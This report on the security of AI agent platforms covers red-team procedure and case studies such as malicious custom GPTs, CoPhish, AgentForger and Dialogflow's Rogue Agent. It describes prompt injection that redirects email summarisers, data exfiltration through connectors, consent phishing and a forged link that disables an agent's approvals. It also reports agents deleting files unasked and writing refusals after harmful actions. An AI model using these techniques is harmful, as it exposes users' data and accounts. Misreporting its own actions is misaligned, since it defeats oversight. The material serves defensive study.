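Models can misplace trust in a similar way. Xie and colleagues asked five models to install a harmful skill, 401 times each. On average, the models installed it in 1.1% of trials, but in 83.9% when another skill had first given it a favourable security review. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate after a favourable review, at 25.2%. In another test, the researchers gave ten models advice that discussed a risky request without approving it. The models' approval rate rose from 15.7% to 34.0%, so some of them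 were treating advice as authorisation.

Finally, users normally can't read the builder's instructions, so someone who uses the leaking summariser doesn't know that it sends a copy elsewhere. A consent prompt may not reveal this either. Like the administrator's approvals, a prompt that covers only access to email omits the destination, so the owner of the data can't consent to it.

### Doesn't every useful system have this property?

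An honest help-desk agent reads sensitive tickets and sends email, and so does an ordinary email program. Any system that receives and sends data allows harmful flows, so finding 96 pairs might show only that the software is useful.

Some evidence suggests that skills that make agents more useful also make them more dangerous. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave honest skills to agents running on five models. The agents' success on ordinary tasks rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points. On harmful requests, the share of runs with an unsafe action also rose by 10.3 points. Wang and colleagues saw no such rise when they installed skills, but they tested only one request, while Zhang and colleagues used more than 300.

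The objection is right that a large number of pairs isn't a flaw in itself. But platforms can differ in whether they let an administrator declare the acceptable flows in advance and then enforce them. If the company in the example needs only 15 of its 96 pairs, it could allow those and refuse the other 81 until somebody makes a case for one. Some platforms offer a rough version of this by letting administrators sort connectors into groups that an agent can't mix.

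A more precise version is information-flow control, which governs where data may go after someone has gained access to it (*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026). The system labels data at its source and keeps the label attached as the agent copies, summarises or combines the data. Before each tool call, it compares the label with the destination. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes blocking every flow from a sensitive source to a less trusted destination, unless someone releases the data in an auditable step. With the leaking summariser, the summary would inherit the inbox's label, and the system would block the outgoing copy regardless of the builder's instructions.

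Agents can still do much of their work under such controls. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that its system, FIDES, handled a wide range of tasks securely with "a modest loss in utility". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes another system, CaMeL, in which one model plans from the user's request and a second model, without tools, reads the untrusted material. A program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before every tool call. CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in a standard test, with comparable task performance.

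Both systems were designed to defend against prompt injection, where the person directing the agent is honest. A malicious builder could write a harmful plan, and separating the plan from untrusted text wouldn't help. The checks on data flow would still help, as long as only the administrator can change them.

A company can also look for dangerous combinations before it deploys a set of tools, as *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) recommends. The paper's automated analysis can miss flows that pass through outside services or through code that a tool generates while running, so a clean result doesn't prove the tools are safe.

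The main drawback of flow control is that labels spread. If an agent keeps one confidential ticket in memory, the system may treat everything it writes afterwards as confidential, even text unrelated to the ticket. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured this spread in a simulation without real language models. Dividing the tools among more agents slowed the spread, because each agent had seen less, but it also created more links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also helped, but no arrangement stopped the spread completely.

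Somebody therefore has to remove labels when it is safe. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls for principled rules for this, and adds that existing methods of tracking data can slow agents down considerably. Allowing only administrators to remove labels prevents malicious builders from doing so, but it also makes honest staff wait for an administrator.

Simpler checks can interfere less with ordinary work. When Zhang and colleagues added a guard that checked each proposed action before the agent took it, the share of runs with unsafe actions fell by 24 to 46 points, and the agents still did better on ordinary tasks than they had without skills. But such a guard can stop only the actions it detects as unsafe, and sending an email to a supplier usually looks routine. Flow control has a similar limit, since a malicious builder can still misuse any of the 15 pairs that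 the company needs.

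## How does a red team test a platform with agents of its own?

With the company's permission, a red team builds malicious agents using the options any employee would have and records what stops them. This tests whether an employee could build something harmful from the options left on, which an administrator may not be able to tell from reading the platform's settings.

Much of the procedure is older than AI agents. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a US government handbook from 2008, had testers imitate a malicious insider by starting with an ordinary employee's access and information.

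### Getting permission

An agent that sends colleagues' email to an outside server looks the same in the logs whether a red team or an attacker built it, so the testers need written permission before they build anything. NIST calls for a signed plan that sets out what the test covers, who may carry it out, how the testers will handle sensitive data and what happens if something goes wrong. The plan also lists off-limits systems, such as a payroll database, and forbidden activities. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a community guide, warns that testers who neglect this preparation risk a job that keeps growing, an unsatisfied client and even legal trouble.

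For an agent platform, the plan should also name the accounts the testers will use to build agents, the people who may receive those agents, and the outside addresses the agents may send data to.

The customer alone can't give full permission for the test, because Copilot Studio runs on Microsoft's computers and a connector may lead to a third company's service. NIST notes that when another party owns part of the network, that owner usually has to consent in writing too.

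Microsoft publishes rules of engagement for testers, which cover its AI services and apply to both customers and the consultants they hire. It encourages them to create test accounts, check whether their own monitoring works, and try to get past the restrictions in an AI system's instructions. They must do all this in a tenant (a customer's own section of the cloud) that they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not use other people's credentials or access other customers' data. A tester who reaches such data by accident must stop, tell Microsoft and delete it.

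Microsoft also forbids using its services to phish other people, that is, to trick them into giving up passwords or other information. The rule affects agent tests because a malicious agent could ask its user for a password. A red team can try such an agent on a test account that one of its members operates. Trying it on unsuspecting staff would appear to break Microsoft's rules, even if their employer had agreed.

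Microsoft offers some legal protection, a "safe harbor", to testers who act in good faith. Those who break the rules may lose their accounts or face legal action. Since 2017, Microsoft has let customers test what they run on Azure, its general cloud service, without asking first, but this doesn't apply to its other cloud services.

A vendor's promise binds only the vendor. It wouldn't settle a complaint from an employee whose email the testers had read, or from the owner of another service that a test agent had contacted. The testers depend on their contract and the law where they work to cover those risks. NIST recommends involving lawyers in any intrusive test. The lawyers can add clauses that limit liability, check whether staff have agreed to monitoring, and decide what the testers may do with personal data they capture.

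Some large financial companies must run attack exercises under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). The company's management body must approve the scope, and outside testers normally need professional insurance and at least five references. A company planning an agent test could borrow a good deal from the regulation, although it isn't about AI agents.

### Turning settings into claims

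The team next reviews the configuration to see which connectors are available, whose credentials agents may use, what data agents can read and what the platform logs. This is quicker than building agents, and it finds known mistakes, such as a missing sign-in requirement. But it shows only what the settings are, and the company wants to know what they prevent.

So the team and the administrator write down what they believe the safeguards do, precisely enough for a test to prove them wrong. "We restrict outside email" is too vague. For the help desk, the list might look like this:

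| Claim | Safeguard behind it | Result that would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| No agent can send ticket text outside the company | Administrator policy | An invented ticket arrives in the testers' outside mailbox |
| Reviewers reject any agent whose description hides where data goes | Review before publication | Reviewers approve such an agent |
| The model won't ask users for passwords | The model's refusals | The agent asks a test user for a password |
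| An agent can't open a user's mail until that user agrees | Consent prompt | The agent reads a test user's mail without a prompt |
| Security staff notice a leak within a day | Logs | A day after a leak, nobody has raised an alarm |

A red team will usually have more claims than it has time to test. NIST advises reproducing both the most likely attacks and the most damaging ones.

### Building the agents without exposing anyone

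The testers then build their agents using ordinary builder accounts, within the administrator's policy. If they use an administrator's rights, or ask someone to switch on an extra connector, the test no longer shows what an employee could do. If they succeed only by exploiting a flaw in the platform's software, that flaw is for the vendor to fix, and Microsoft's rules require them to report it and stop after a first proof of concept.

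If a test could expose personal data, NIST suggests running it on a separate system with false data. For the help desk, that system would hold invented staff, mailboxes and tickets. Each ticket can contain a name that appears nowhere else, so that if the name turns up in the outside mailbox, the testers know which ticket leaked.

Test systems usually differ from the real ones, which causes testers to miss weaknesses. The team should copy the administrator's policies into the test system and compare it with the real one before starting. NIST also warns that administrators sometimes tighten their settings for an announced test and loosen them afterwards. Keeping the test date secret helps prevent this.

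The European Commission accepts more risk to make its exercises realistic. They run on live systems, and the active phase lasts at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the company knows about the exercises, because staff who expect an attack are more alert than usual.

An agent test may also need the live platform, for example to find out whether the real security staff notice a leak. The testers can still use invented accounts there and share each agent only with those accounts. They shouldn't use a link that works for the whole organisation, because a real employee might open the agent. If the test includes the reviewers and they approve a malicious agent, someone who knows about the test has to intercept it before it reaches the catalogue.

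Sending hostile prompts straight to the model would be easier than using agents, but it tests less of the platform. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examined PyRIT, a popular open-source toolkit from Microsoft that sends such prompts, adapts them over several turns and scores the replies. PyRIT doesn't natively model an agent's state, authorisation or use of tools, so any role or permission in the test is only part of the text. It can therefore help show whether a model would comply with a request to email the payroll file, but not whether the platform would block the email.

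### Recording what stopped each agent

For each agent, the testers record the harm they intended it to cause, whether that harm happened, and which safeguard responded and when. They should judge the outcome by what happened to the data, not by what the agent wrote. In *DTap*, the set of agent tests described at the end of this section, agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits frequently carried out a harmful action and then wrote a refusal. A tester who read only the final reply would have thought the refusal had prevented the harm.

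An agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. The model may choose the wrong tool, or the builder may have written muddled instructions. To rule this out, testers can first check that the agent works in an environment with the safeguard switched off. They should also run each agent several times, since a model can respond differently to the same request. The safeguard has failed even if the agent leaks data in only one run out of five.

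A safeguard that stops an attack early can keep testers from learning whether the others work. If the administrator's policy blocks the email connector, the testers have confirmed the policy, but they don't know whether the model would have refused to send the message or whether anyone would have noticed it in the logs. In the European exercises, the control team can give testers who are stuck a "leg-up", such as access to the next system, if the supervising authority agrees. An agent team can similarly have the administrator open the connector in the test environment. The team should record later results in a separate column, because a real builder wouldn't have had that help.

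The plan should also cover what happens if the security staff catch the test, so that they don't report it to outsiders as a real breach. The testers may come across somebody else's malicious agent. NIST recommends that testers who find a real intruder report it at once and stop testing the affected systems while the company responds.

### Repairing, retesting and removing

Administrators who see a weakness often want to fix it immediately and have the testers confirm the fix the same day. NIST asks them to follow the company's normal process for changes. The European Commission has the attackers and defenders replay the attack together afterwards. For an agent platform, such a replay would let the security staff check their logs for each step and find any that left no trace.

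A retest should try to cause the same harm by other routes as well as repeat the original steps. Blueinfy describes a company that was about to give its staff Claude Cowork, Anthropic's AI workspace. The testers reached files outside a user's assigned area, and the company closed that route. On the retest, they reached files outside the area again by combining other permitted tools. Repeating only the original steps would have missed this second route. It existed because the company had fixed a setting, but nothing enforced the boundary at the level where the tools ran.

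Somebody has to remove the test agents when the test is over, because a forgotten one with a working connection is still a malicious agent, and the next person to find it may not know what it does. The European rules call for testers to securely delete the passwords they captured, remove any malicious software and use "kill switches" tied to the test's scope and dates. On an agent platform, the clean-up should also cover copies, shared links, schedules, skills, stored sign-ins and the test accounts themselves. In Microsoft's Agent Builder, the team has to check both the catalogue version and the version shared by link.

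### Blueinfy's test of Copilot Studio

Blueinfy's engagement for a client it calls ACME also centered on a configuration review, followed by tests with agents built within policy. The client had set up its policies and controls beforehand. Blueinfy describes the work as "focused" and "time-bound". The scope covered agent configuration, the data agents could reach, connector restrictions, safety settings and a simulation with custom agents.

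The configuration review was meant to identify risky settings, recommend controls and mark the features that needed rules before anyone enabled them. The testers then built malicious agents, and honest ones to manipulate, so that they wouldn't disrupt the agents staff relied on. They tried five scenarios:

- overriding an agent's instructions through prompt injection
- taking data out through permitted channels, such as email connectors
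- using communication between agents to get from one to another
- building "rogue agents" to send data to outside servers or trick users out of their passwords
- reaching tools connected through MCP without proper authentication.

Blueinfy reports that it could send its own servers the emails and attachments of an agent's unsuspecting users, as well as employees' feedback responses. The testers could also redirect legitimate agents that summarised email or posted summaries to Microsoft Teams. They could make these agents send the summaries to an outside server by putting hostile instructions in an email or a submitted form, without changing the agents' settings.

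The testers also used MCP tools without authentication and got full access to sensitive data such as contract financials. This is an ordinary failure of access control, and an attacker might not have needed an agent to exploit it. Finally, Blueinfy found that the platform's built-in controls depend on the customer's configuration.

An earlier version of Blueinfy's case study was vaguer about the leaks, but it said that limited logging and weak detection of abnormal activity had left malicious activity unrestricted while the agents were running. This was Blueinfy's only comment on whether the defenders could have caught the agents in action, and the current version omits it without explanation.

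The case study is useful evidence that malicious agents can work on a real company's platform, but it supports little beyond that. Outsiders can't check it with the client because the client's name is a placeholder. Blueinfy doesn't say how many agents were built, stopped or detected, so the testers may have succeeded with two agents out of two or two out of forty. It doesn't identify the settings involved, so readers can't tell whether the client left a control unused or Copilot Studio itself was limited. It also doesn't say whether the emails belonged to real employees or to test accounts. Blueinfy has a commercial interest in the results because it sells such tests.

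Blueinfy's later articles make such a test part of a larger programme. Blueinfy recommends reviewing the configuration and simulating attacks before a company opens a platform to its staff. It recommends continuous automated scanning afterwards, when staff may be creating and changing agents faster than anyone can review them. It also recommends individual tests for agents that come from external marketplaces or from teams working outside the central platform.

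The scanning sorts agents into three tiers of risk. Blueinfy puts agents in the low tier if they have a narrow job and rely on public or read-only sources. On its sales page, it suggests exporting new and changed agents about every two hours, passing the low-risk ones without further testing and examining the rest by hand. Some sorting seems unavoidable in a company with thousands of agents. But the sorting rules then become a safeguard too, so a red team should check which tier its own malicious agents end up in.

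### Scoring against harmless twins

Suppose another team does keep count. It builds 20 malicious agents, and the safeguard it is testing stops 18 of them. That count alone doesn't show that the safeguard works well, because one that blocked every agent, including harmless ones, would have stopped all 20.

The red team gives each malicious agent a harmless twin with the same connectors. One malicious agent summarises support tickets and emails a copy to an outsider who has no right to see it. Its twin uses the same ticket database and email connector to send a repair company the tickets it needs. If the team tests 20 such pairs and the safeguard stops 18 malicious agents and 7 twins, it catches 90% of the malicious agents and wrongly blocks 35% of the harmless ones.

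The pairs contain more information than the two percentages. Suppose all seven blocked twins belonged to malicious agents that the safeguard also stopped:

| | Twin blocked | Twin allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious agent stopped | 7 pairs | 11 pairs |
| Malicious agent missed | 0 pairs | 2 pairs |

The safeguard blocked the malicious agent and allowed its harmless twin in 11 pairs. In another seven it blocked both, so it may have been reacting to the connectors they shared rather than to anything the malicious agent did. The administrator could check whether a narrower rule, such as a list of approved recipients, would let the twins in those seven pairs through.

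The 35% applies to honest agents that have the same connectors as the malicious ones. An agent that only answers questions from a manual would probably be blocked less often, so the rate for the whole company is probably lower. If 200 honest agents use those connectors, the safeguard would block about 70 of them. How much that matters depends on what blocking involves. An extra consent prompt takes a user a few seconds, while a refused connector may end a project.

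With only 20 pairs, both percentages are rough. If the pairs were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 68% to 99% for the catch rate and 15% to 59% for wrongful blocks. A second safeguard that caught 17 of 20 would not be clearly worse.

### What a clean result proves

If a team builds 30 malicious agents and the platform stops every one, the bypass rate (the share of malicious agents that would get through) could still be well above zero.

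If the true bypass rate is *p*, each agent has a chance of 1 − *p* of being stopped, and the chance that all 30 are stopped is (1 − *p*)³⁰. With a bypass rate of 10%, that chance is about 4%, so a clean result would be surprising. With a rate of 5% it is about 21%, so a clean result wouldn't be surprising at all. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 9.5%, or about 10%.

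A common shortcut for estimating the bound is to divide 3 by the number of agents. To bring the bound down to 1%, the team would need about 300 agents and no failures.

This calculation assumes that the team drew its 30 agents at random from all the malicious agents someone might build, and that the results are independent. Neither assumption is likely to be true. Nobody has a list of possible malicious agents to draw from. If the testers made 30 small variations on one idea, their sample is closer to one agent than to 30.

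A low average bypass rate doesn't protect a platform that lets builders keep trying. If only 1% of malicious configurations get through, an attacker who tries 100 of them at random without being caught has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. Attackers don't choose at random, and one who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts. A test should therefore also record whether anyone notices a builder's failed attempts.

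A clean result also goes out of date. When the vendor changes the model or the administrator approves a connector, some of the 30 agents may start to work. The team can keep descriptions of its agents in a secure place and rebuild the agents after a major change.

A single success is easier to interpret. If one agent gets an invented ticket out of the company, that disproves the claim that no agent can, regardless of how the team chose its agents.

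### Searching for unsafe configurations

Software can now search for harmful agent configurations instead of sampling configurations at random. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) looked for ones that seem harmless but lead to harm. It modelled its agents on OpenClaw, a personal assistant whose behaviour depends on text files that hold its personality, its memory, facts about its user and a list of tasks to perform at regular intervals.

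The researchers took the 473 most downloaded skills from the public registry ClawHub. A language model proposed two to five harmful actions for each skill, such as raising a loudspeaker's volume to unsafe levels. The researchers then dropped the minor ones, leaving 1,590 target actions.

The search for each target action starts from a freshly installed agent. In each round, one model suggests changes to the agent's files that might lead it to take the action, and other models write them, producing five new versions. The changes may not request the action openly or hide instructions. Each version then runs with simulated tools, which return realistic output without affecting any real service, and another model judges how close the agent came to taking the action. The next round usually builds on one of the more promising versions, but a fifth of the time the program picks at random from all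 earlier versions to avoid getting stuck on one idea. The search stops when it succeeds or after 25 rounds, which is 125 versions.

A search counted as successful only if the agent performed the action and the judge rated the run as unsafe. The second condition excluded cases where the simulated user had approved the action. People checked 200 of the judge's decisions and found 98.5% of them correct.

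The search succeeded for 39.2% of the target actions, and 75.1% of the skills had at least one success. A separate judging model rated 91.8% of the successful configurations as benign. The successful configurations differed from a fresh installation in only 2.5 files on average, and 68.7% of them changed the list of regular tasks. While working through that list, agents tended to act without asking the user for confirmation. They also sometimes took vague instructions to an extreme and deleted large numbers of files or messages that nobody had asked them to delete.

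Nöther and colleagues compared the search with four other methods on the 100 most downloaded skills:

| Method | Skills with a problem | Target actions achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scan (VirusTotal) | 15% | Not applicable |
| OpenClaw's scan of the skill file | 38% | Not applicable |
| User openly asks for the harmful action | 3% | 1.3% |
| Prompt injection through a tool's output | 25% | 7.8% |
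| CONTRA | 80% | 38.2% |

As with Zhou and colleagues' pairs of skills, scanning the files misses most of this harm because it appears only when the agent runs. Red teams should also take the low score for open requests as a warning. If a test agent fails because someone asked it outright to do harm, the testers learn little beyond how the model handles refusals.

The results of Nöther and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that a misconfigured agent is substantially more dangerous than one under attack by an outsider. The search could try up to 125 configurations and keep the one that worked, so 38.2% isn't the chance that any particular configuration causes harm. They didn't measure how often real users write such configurations. They also tested only open models, mostly Gemma4-31b, and the leading commercial models may be safer. In a smaller test of 25 skills and five models,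 success rates ranged from 32.5% to 75.3%.

This study has no attacker, so the successful configurations are careless rather than malicious. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use the method to misconfigure agents on purpose, and they planned to inform ClawHub's maintainers before publishing. Such a search can give a red team ideas, takes few resources and puts no real user at risk. The testers would still have to rebuild the promising configurations on the company's own platform, because the simulation has no connector policy, reviewer or security staff.

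### Testing honest agents under attack

The largest of these test sets is *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, from May 2026, which mainly covers honest agents. It simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and contains 6,682 tasks. In 1,998 of them an outsider attacks through planted text or a tampered tool or skill, and in 1,878 the user is the attacker. The other 2,806 involve no attack.

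Each attack comes with a program that inspects the simulated services afterwards, for example to see whether a payment went through or data reached the attacker's account. A red team can check the results of its invented tickets in the same way.

The table gives the results for six of the eight agents tested.

| Agent software and model | Outsider's attacks that succeeded | User's attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
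|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |

Far fewer attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 when it ran with OpenClaw instead of OpenAI's toolkit, and it completed almost as many ordinary tasks. A test of the model alone would have missed this difference, which is another reason to test complete agents.

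The ordinary tasks serve a similar purpose to the harmless twins. In customer relations software, outsiders' attacks on an agent running GPT-OSS-120B succeeded only 9.3% of the time, but the agent completed only 4.2% of the ordinary tasks there. It was too incapable to do much for users or attackers, so the low attack rate isn't evidence of good security. Unlike the twins, the ordinary tasks measure whether an agent can do its job, not whether a safeguard would block an honest agent that has the same connectors as a malicious one.

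The success rates depend on how the researchers chose the attacks. They refined each attack for up to ten rounds against a stand-in agent, typically one running GPT-5.1, then replayed the attacks that worked, unchanged, on the other agents. Every agent therefore faced the same attacks, but a real attacker could adapt to the target and might do better. The work took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours, far more than a company could spend on testing its own platform. Several of the researchers work at Virtue AI, which also helped fund the study.

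None of the attackers in DTap is the agent's builder. The closest case is an outsider who tampers with one of the agent's skills, which are part of its configuration, like the builder's instructions. These attacks succeeded 83.3% of the time against Google's agent, compared with 26.7% for text planted in places like emails. Against Claude Code, the rates were 27.8% and 19.7%. Models may be more likely to follow malicious instructions in their configuration than in the content they read, which would help a malicious builder. But the skill results may rest on very few attempts, since 83.3% and 27.8% match 15 and 5 successes out of 18.

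## What did researchers find on commercial platforms, and what did vendors fix?

The attackers in DTap were users and outsiders. Other researchers have acted as the agent's builder on platforms run by OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. They sometimes used only permitted settings and sometimes also exploited a flaw in the platform's software. The vendors fixed the flaws, but they mostly kept the permitted features and changed the rules governing them.

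### Seven malicious GPTs

By January 2024, two months after OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (Antebi, Azulay and colleagues, 2024) had shown how easily a builder could turn one against its users. Using only the settings available to every builder, the team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel built seven GPTs that posed as helpful assistants.

Five of the seven agents gave harmful programming help. One advised its user to go back to an old version of Java with a well-known security hole, then added code that exploited the hole. Two wrote code that worked but left the user's program open to attack. A fourth supplied code that would erase part of Windows, and the fifth replaced a popular software library with a malicious lookalike. When a user had trouble logging in to Discord, a chat service, the "General IT Expert" sent them to a fake login page.

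The last of the seven, "Psychology", is the most similar to the leaking summariser. It offered emotional support and promised privacy, but it sent each message to the researchers' server. OpenAI had given an assurance that builders couldn't see users' chats. The GPT had to ask for permission before contacting the server, but Antebi and colleagues expected that people who trusted OpenAI wouldn't open the request to see what it would send. They didn't test this on users.

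OpenAI already had some defences. It flagged and removed some of the GPTs, and other attacks didn't work as planned. The researchers say they got past many of these defences but don't give a count. Their work therefore shows that such GPTs were possible in early 2024, but not what share would have survived.

The researchers also gave ChatGPT transcripts of the malicious conversations and asked whether anything was wrong. It identified the problem in all of them except those where a GPT stole information. That exception makes sense for "Psychology", because the visible conversation was ordinary and the harm came from where the messages were sent. The researchers also proposed checking each GPT's configuration before release.

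None of the seven depended on a software flaw. OpenAI could have stopped "Psychology" by removing links to outside services, but that would also have broken every legitimate GPT that used one.

### CoPhish: a Microsoft page with an attacker's agent on it

Many online services let a user give another program access to their account without revealing the password, usually through a standard called OAuth. A consent screen lists the access the program requests. If the user agrees, the service issues a token, a digital pass that the program presents whenever it uses the account. In consent phishing, an attacker persuades the user to approve a program the attacker controls. The consent screen is genuine, and the attacker never needs the password.

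In October 2025, Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a company that sells monitoring software, described a phishing attack that uses a Copilot Studio agent and called it CoPhish. Someone building an agent in Copilot Studio can choose where its login button leads, add steps to the sign-in sequence, and publish the agent on a demonstration page at a Microsoft web address. An attacker can do all of this in their own tenant, so the victim's company doesn't need to have any agents.

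Datadog Security Labs built such an agent and traced what a victim would see. The page looked much like Microsoft's Copilot. The login button led to a consent request for a malicious program, and after agreeing, the user could chat with the agent as normal. By then the agent had forwarded the user's token to an outside server without notifying them. In the test, the token gave access to the user's email and notes.

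Microsoft's consent rules determined who could fall for this. At the time, ordinary employees could grant access to their email, chats, calendar and notes, but only to a program registered inside their own company, so an attacker needed an account there to target them. Administrators who manage applications could approve any such request from any program, inside or outside the company. A complete outsider therefore had to fool one of these administrators, who were fairly few but could each grant a great deal of access.

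Microsoft called CoPhish a social engineering technique, one that relies on deceiving people, and said it would work to address it, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked*.

Microsoft was already tightening its consent rules. In 2020 it introduced a setting that restricts employees from approving unverified outside programs. From July 2025, its default policy stopped employees from granting access to files and SharePoint sites. A further change, due in late October 2025, was to stop them from granting access to email, chats and calendars too, leaving only notes. Microsoft announced this change before Datadog Security Labs published its post, and the change covered most of what an ordinary employee could have given away.

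Microsoft's change to its consent policy didn't protect administrators, because the policy doesn't apply to them. A builder could also still point the login button at any address, including a fake login page that asks for a password and bypasses the consent rules. Forbidding agents to use their builders' credentials wouldn't help either, because a CoPhish agent takes the user's access.

CoPhish used only permitted features. Datadog Security Labs advises companies to set a stricter consent policy than Microsoft's default, to stop ordinary employees from registering new programs, and to watch for new agents and edited sign-in sequences. Watching for new agents helps only if the attacker builds the agent in the company's own tenant. Otherwise, the company's best evidence is its record of who consented to what.

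### AgentForger: an agent built by a link

In the AgentForger case, a flaw let an outsider create an agent under an honest employee's identity. Zenity Labs, the research arm of the security firm Zenity, found that a link to ChatGPT's agent-building page could contain instructions for the assistant that builds agents. When someone clicked the link, the page carried out those instructions in that person's account as soon as it opened.

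Web developers call this kind of flaw cross-site request forgery. A website receives a request from a logged-in user's browser and treats it as intentional, even though an outsider triggered it. A forged request usually does one thing, such as changing an email address. In this case the request reached an assistant that could choose tools, change settings and publish the result, so one click could produce a complete agent.

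The employee had to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to workspace agents, and have already connected at least one service, such as Outlook or Slack. No new consent screen appeared because the employee had consented to those connections earlier. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* points out that the attacker still needed a phishing message to get the employee to click.

In the researchers' test, the assistant attached the employee's connected services to the new agent, turned off the approvals, published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes. It also started the agent in preview mode, which builders use to try out their agents. An agent in preview acts on real accounts, with whatever approval settings the builder has just chosen. From then on, the agent followed instructions in the attacker's emails and sent back the results.

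Zenity Labs then gave the agent a series of tasks with the approvals off. It mapped the organisation's people, projects and meetings from email, chat, calendars and shared files. It found the terms of a possible merger, a board presentation about missed revenue and planned job cuts, a staff list with everyone's pay, and a password in Slack. It also sent colleagues a Teams message in the employee's name, with a link to a fake login page. The researchers report these successes but don't say how many attempts the model refused or got wrong.

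Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. Zenity made it public on 23 July and said that OpenAI had removed the part of the link that carried the instructions.

The researchers had named two causes, however. The page ran instructions from a link without asking, and those instructions could change the approval settings and the schedule. They could therefore turn off a safeguard that was meant to check them and keep a person in control. Removing the link parameter dealt with the first cause but left in place the features that the agent used afterwards.

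Schedules and adjustable approvals are ordinary parts of the product, and OpenAI advertises that its agents keep working while the user is away. A malicious employee, or an intruder in an employee's account, could still build a similar agent by hand if the administrator left the same options open.

OpenAI's help page warns builders to use the approval controls for risky work and to avoid unintended data leaks, but a malicious builder will ignore this advice. According to OpenAI, administrators can enforce limits across the whole workspace on the values an app action accepts, in addition to any limits the builder sets. If an administrator had used this to restrict outgoing email to company addresses, the agent couldn't have emailed its results to the attacker, though it could still have sent the Teams message to colleagues.

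### Google's chatbots and the code they shared

Banks, health care companies and shops use Google's Dialogflow CX platform for customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. In July 2026, the security firm Varonis published a flaw in the platform under the name Rogue Agent.

A builder on this platform can add custom code to an agent, for example to look up an order. Google runs the code on its own servers. Varonis found that all the agents with custom code in one customer's project shared a single environment, and code from any of them could alter the program that ran the code for all of them. Someone who could edit one of these agents could therefore take over the others.

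Varonis tested this in its own Google account. It read other agents' conversations and made those agents ask users to log in again, so that users would enter their passwords in the chat. The request appeared to come from the company's usual chatbot.

The environment could also send data to the internet even when the customer had used Google's controls to keep data within a set boundary. It exposed an access token for one of Google's own accounts, though that account had few privileges.

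According to The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026), the attacker needed permission to edit at least one agent that used custom code, and customers without such agents weren't affected. A disgruntled contractor who maintained one minor agent of this kind could have carried out the attack, and so could anyone who had stolen the contractor's account.

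Varonis reported the problem in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and finished in June, about seven months after the report. OpenAI fixed AgentForger in four days, but removing a parameter from a link is probably much easier than changing how a cloud service runs its customers' code.

The problem arose partly from a feature Google intended, which let builders run their own code, and partly from a flaw that let one agent's code control the others. Varonis still recommends that customers review past edits and confirm that they approved each piece of custom code.

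An earlier case on the same platform involved no custom code. A builder with permission to edit an agent's links to outside services could set those links to sign in as the platform's own service account. That account had more access than the builder, so this setting extended the builder's access from one agent to the whole project. *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates this as a high-severity vulnerability. Google fixed it on its own servers in February 2025, and customers did not need to take any action.

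Tenable, another security firm, described a similar problem with the tools that builders attach to Dialogflow agents. In both cases the agent was a confused deputy, and the builder could make it misuse its permissions just by picking a menu option.

### BluePhishing: one consent, up to 250 agent accounts

Microsoft's Entra service holds the accounts of a company's employees, and a newer part of it, Entra Agent ID, gives agents their own accounts. A developer makes a blueprint, a template that sets what the agents may do, and then creates individual agent accounts from it. A company can accept a blueprint from an outside supplier, much as it accepts an outside app.

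*BluePhishing*, which the email security company Proofpoint published in November 2026, describes how an attacker can abuse that arrangement. It starts from the point that Microsoft built agent accounts on the model it already used for apps, and that the accounts inherited many of the same weaknesses.

*250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the research, describes how an attacker makes a blueprint in their own tenant and sends the victim a link to Microsoft's real consent screen. An administrator can approve the blueprint's permissions for the entire organisation, while an ordinary employee can grant only the access they have. Entra then automatically gives the blueprint the right to create agent accounts inside the victim's organisation, so a single consent may give the attacker as many as 250 of them.

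The new accounts can inherit permissions from the blueprint. In the test, Proofpoint used one to read information about the organisation's users and groups. It also found that permissions inherited this way from a user did not appear in Entra, so an administrator inspecting the new accounts would not have seen everything they could do. The administrator could control the original consent but couldn't take away the blueprint's right to create agents on its own.

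The attack doesn't need a language model. The attacker obtains accounts that Microsoft intended for agents, but could operate them with an ordinary program. BluePhishing is therefore more an example of a weakness in the identities that platforms now give agents than of a malicious agent.

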